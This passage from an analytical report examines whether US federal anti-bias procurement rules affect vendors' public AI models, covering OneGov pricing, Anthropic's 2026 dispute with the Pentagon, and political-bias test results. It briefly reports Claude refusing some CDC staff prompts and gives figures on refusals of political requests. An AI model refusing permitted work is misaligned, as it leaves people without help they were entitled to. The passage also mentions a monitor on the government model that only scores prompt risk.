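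The custom models vendors have announced are all for national security or, in xAI's case, also for science. Agencies have the most freedom to ignore the bias rules in national security work. The civilian departments that must follow the rules are buying public models, or models that appear to be public. If officials found one of these products biased and a prompt could not fix it, the vendor would have no separate civilian model to retrain.

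### What agencies pay

Agencies can buy most of these products through OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide software deals. The first AI deals, in August 2025, priced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year and Gemini for Government at $0.47. GSA also obtained both Claude for Government and Anthropic's ordinary business product for $1. An Anthropic executive promised agencies "the same advanced AI tools" that private companies were using.

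OpenAI and Anthropic have since switched to charging by the number of tokens used. The table gives the terms in *Buy SI*, GSA's price list. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

| Product | August 2025 price | Terms in late November 2026 | Eligible governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal |
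| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off usage until January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 | Federal |

Google has extended its original price for Gemini twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Grok for Government costs $0.42 per agency until March 2027.

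A nominal fee cannot pay for a separate model. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people in government access, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At $1 an order, 120 orders bring in $120. Anthropic's list price for Claude for Government in mid-2026 was $60 per user per month, or $7.2 million a year for an agency with 10,000 users.

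Vendors may have accepted these prices to win later sales. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman analyses the deals as loss leaders, products that a company sells below cost to bring in other business. She wrote that the price makes the purchase seem low-risk while "the true economics" arrive later, including the cost of depending on the product and a weaker negotiating position. Agencies may be technically able to switch, but their staff will have built months of projects and habits around one tool. Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings, but should we buy into it?* (2025) also compares the deals to loss leaders.

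A vendor with this strategy could justify spending money on a government model before the government paid for it. But it would also want to limit its losses, and an existing product is the cheapest thing to give an agency. The 2025 deals fit this pattern because they covered commercial products and close copies of them.

Later events partly support Tillipman's analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic started charging for use once agencies had come to rely on their products, although both still offer large discounts. Tillipman also predicted that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal", but GSA was still able to drop a major vendor in early 2026, when it terminated Anthropic's OneGov contract during the dispute over military uses of Claude. Anthropic was back in the programme by the autumn. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) described agencies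 as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing" while they waited for the new terms.

Usage-based pricing lets vendors earn substantial revenue from government. Anthropic estimates that its new discounts will save the government $1 billion. If that sum is the 40% discount, the government would pay Anthropic the other 60%, or $1.5 billion, by January 2029, which is roughly $670 million a year. This is only a forecast, and much of the money would go on the computing needed to answer requests. The contracts also don't require agencies to spend a minimum amount, so a vendor that trained a separate model would take on a fixed cost without knowing how much it would earn. Still, a tenth of the forecast revenue would cover the $50 million a year assumed for a separate model in the invented example above.

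Not all of this revenue depends on the federal bias rules, because state and local governments can now use the same discounts. OpenAI put the eligible workforce at about 23 million people (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). GSA counts roughly 3.5 million federal employees with access to AI tools through OneGov, so most of the 23 million probably work for governments that the federal rules do not bind. A vendor could sell those governments its public model and train a separate one for federal agencies, but then only federal revenue would help pay for the separate model.

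The new, higher prices give a vendor more reason to stay in the federal market, though they don't make a separate model cheaper than changing the public one. They therefore matter most for a vendor whose public customers would strongly resist a change. When agencies paid $1, that vendor might have given up federal sales, but now it could earn enough from them to pay for a second model.

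## Would a separate government model protect the public's models from the rules?

A vendor that sells federal agencies a separate model can leave its public model as it is. It has accepted the expense of running two models, which might otherwise have pushed it into changing both. But a separate government model does not protect the public model from political pressure. Officials may judge a company by the chatbot that they and their voters use, whatever it sells to agencies, and the company may change that chatbot to stay in favour.

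When President Trump announced the order, he complained about AI models in general, not just government software, saying in a speech quoted by Roose that the American people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". Republicans had been complaining about public chatbots since early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of the Founding Fathers, well over a year before any purchasing rule existed. By November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*. Anthropic faced this criticism even though it was already supplying Claude Gov to defence and intelligence users.

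### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the government acted against Anthropic, the one vendor that almost certainly had a separate government model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account and describes how Claude Gov differs from the public Claude. On the commercial product, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. It cannot affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

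The Pentagon wanted even fewer limits. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions or designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

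The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Within a week GSA had suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the shared AI platform GSA runs for agencies, the Office of Personnel Management had blocked Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended Claude for Government. These civilian agencies had no part in the weapons dispute. Anthropic put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars in cancelled, shortened or delayed contracts, according to TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist*.

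Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. The judge also found that the designation broke the statute Hegseth had relied on, which concerns sabotage by adversaries. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But the Pentagon had also excluded Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

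Anthropic was therefore still shut out of the Pentagon's systems when it signed its new OneGov deal with GSA on 27 October. Civilian agencies had already returned to Claude. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* that the Department of Health and Human Services, which had moved to disable Claude after Trump's post, was planning to buy Claude models without competitive bidding. Anthropic said weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February.

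The dispute was over limits on use, and nobody in the court's account complained that Claude's answers leaned left. The Pentagon warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in its four-page justification, but as a sabotage risk. The dispute therefore cannot show that the government would punish a company for its public chatbot's politics. But officials were unwilling to confine the dispute to the product that caused it. They objected to the terms attached to a military model, and their response took the ordinary Claude away from civilian staff and threatened Anthropic's private business with military contractors. A dispute over the public chatbot could presumably spread to government sales in the same way.

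According to the order, the government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who were using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. This comes closer to the pressure route, because government lawyers were citing the public model's behaviour in a case about the military one. The judge, however, found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic had resolved the problem.

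Even this much pressure did not get the Pentagon what it had demanded in February, and eight months later Anthropic was signing a larger deal with GSA. The August ruling may also make officials more careful about punishing a vendor openly. But its protection is narrow, because the case concerned the company's own criticism, not its chatbot's answers, and the judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever vendor it likes.

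Officials have also overlooked a public chatbot's record. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) reports that a coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, told OMB that buying Grok violated the executive order. The coalition cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust denial talking points. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. The pressure on a vendor may depend more on its standing with the White House than on its chatbot's test scores.

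### Have the public models changed?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the order and reported good results for their newest public models.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its earlier models, GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. On those figures, the improvement is only three or four hundredths of a point. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the models' answers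 more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

This compares models from before and after the order, but OpenAI released GPT-5 only two weeks after Trump signed the order, so most of its training must have come earlier.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican version. A model scored well if it answered both with similar depth, engagement and evidence. The grader was Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, which invites suspicion, but GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time in a check on a smaller sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. A bigger weakness is that Anthropic tested Claude with its public system prompt, which asks for balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini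 with no system prompt.

Later Claude models have become more even-handed even without a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights, gives an even-handedness score of 98.3% with no system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals of political requests fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain therefore seems to come from training, and the public received it. But it was mostly on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user, which are not typical work in a federal office.

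Independent tests gave less favorable results. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a June 2026 Washington Post project that put political questions to six models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives fuller results than the Taiwanese summary cited earlier and corrects it on two points. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers, not nearly all, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57%, not 47%.

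| Company | Even-handed, Anthropic's test (2025) | Left-leaning arguments only, Washington Post (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 43% (Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | Not tested |
| Gab | Not tested | 50% (Arya) |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |

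The four companies in both tests rank in the same order, though the top three are nearly tied in Anthropic's. The size of the problem differs sharply between the two columns because they measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still give only one side when a user asks what it thinks. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Post's methodology "doesn't hold up". The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a balanced answer would not always be truthful.

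The Post's results allow a rough check on the federal rules, because the Post also tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Gab, a right-wing social media platform, neither of which is among the government's main AI suppliers. If the rules had made the suppliers' public models more balanced, those models should show less slant than DeepSeek's and Gab's. Three of them do, but GPT-5.5 has the strongest slant of any model tested. Without earlier figures from the same test, even the three better results may have nothing to do with the rules.

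Studies from before the order also found that models leaned left. *POW* (2025) describes earlier work in which ChatGPT leaned left on 14 of 15 political tests. People who judged answers from 24 models for the researcher Justin Grimmer saw at least a slight leftward slant in all of them, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. In March 2026, eight months after the order, *PoliticsBench* (2026) still placed seven of eight models on the left, between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 to +100. Grok averaged slightly right of centre, but the difference from zero was not statistically significant.

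These measurements all depend heavily on the questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models that leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire moved to the centre when asked to vote in 48 actual Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 sided with the majority of voters 97.9% of the time, although it may have known the results. Grok voted no on all but three, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative, so a test of only progressive proposals would have made it look very right-wing. Differences like these could easily hide a small change in a model's slant after July 2025.

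### Why did vendors work on balance?

A change in a public model counts as spillover only if the government's rule caused it, and vendors had other reasons to work on political balance. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT is useful for exploring ideas only if people trust it to be objective. Anthropic wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair. Both companies sell to a politically divided country and would have had these reasons without any federal rule.

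Much of the work also predates the order. Anthropic lists respect for "traditional values and institutions" among the traits it has trained into its models since early 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and it had reported political-bias results for each new model since February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* mistakes the line about traditional values for proof that Anthropic was giving in to current political demands. Fortune had to correct a similar mistake in Roytburg's article, which had misstated when the bias training began and why.

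The order may still have sped up the work or made companies more eager to publicize it. Anthropic published its test while Sacks was attacking the company, shortly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about it. In *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), Axios discussed OpenAI's results in the context of the order and noted that companies did not yet know how to comply.

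By November 2025 Anthropic had updated the system prompt of its public chatbot to ask for balanced information, neutral terms and no unsolicited political opinions. This small change is the best candidate for one made under pressure, though its timing does not prove the cause. If pressure was the cause, having a separate government model, Claude Gov, did not protect the public chatbot. Anthropic also needed no expensive retraining to respond, because a prompt can change a public chatbot as cheaply as a government one.

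### What do agencies see?

The documents that vendors give agencies under M-26-04 could create another link between the government and public markets. Vendors do not appear to have published these submissions. But the memorandum's minimum list includes model, system or data cards, and the large developers already publish them for their public models. Anthropic's card also has the paired political prompts that Vought gave as an example in the longer list. For a civilian product that runs the public model, the vendor could give the agency the public card.

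If vendors submit test results from their public models, officials are judging the government product by tests of the public one, and the easiest way for a company to improve its federal paperwork is to raise those scores. A company with a separate government model would have to test and document that model as well.

The cards vary a great deal. Hickok points out that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias", and that the memorandum neither specifies how much detail a card must have nor requires an independent evaluation. The public also cannot see what "government versions" vendors have supplied, or the results of any tests agencies have run on them.

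### How could someone compare the two versions?

None of the evaluations above covers a government product, and apparently no one has published a test that gives the same political prompts to the government and public versions of one model. GSA could run one, since its October clause lets it test for bias, and so could researchers working with an agency that has access to the government version. Anthropic's 1,350 prompt pairs are free to use. A good test would also include plain questions like the Post's, because a model can do well on one kind of prompt and badly on the other.

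The testers should question each version twice, once through the ordinary chat application and once without a system prompt through the API, the direct connection that programmers use. Together, the results would help show which layer the vendor had changed.

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The versions match in both settings | The vendor has made no political change for the government |
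| They differ in the application but match through the API | A government system prompt or filter |
| They differ through the API too | Different weights, or a filter that also covers the API |

Testers should question both versions on the same days, because chatbots' political answers can change over time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) examines this problem. Testers should also compare the public version with itself to see how much its answers vary by chance. If each pair either passes or fails and both versions pass about 95% of the time, a gap of less than about 1.6 percentage points across 1,350 pairs could easily be due to chance. Graders should not know which version wrote an answer.

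Such a test would show whether the government gets a different model, but not whether the rules changed the public one. Two matching versions might both have changed, or neither might have. To measure spillover, researchers would need to give the same test to public models from before and after the order, and to models from companies that do not sell to the government. The estimate would be

spillover = (*V*₂ − *V*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁),

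where *V* is the average score of the federal vendors' public models, *C* is the average for the other companies, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. If the vendors rose from 80 to 90 while the others rose from 80 to 86, the estimate would be 4 points. It would be too low if political pressure had also moved companies with no federal contracts, and too high if the federal vendors would have improved faster anyway. Vendors regularly withdraw old models, so the "before" scores become harder to collect every year.
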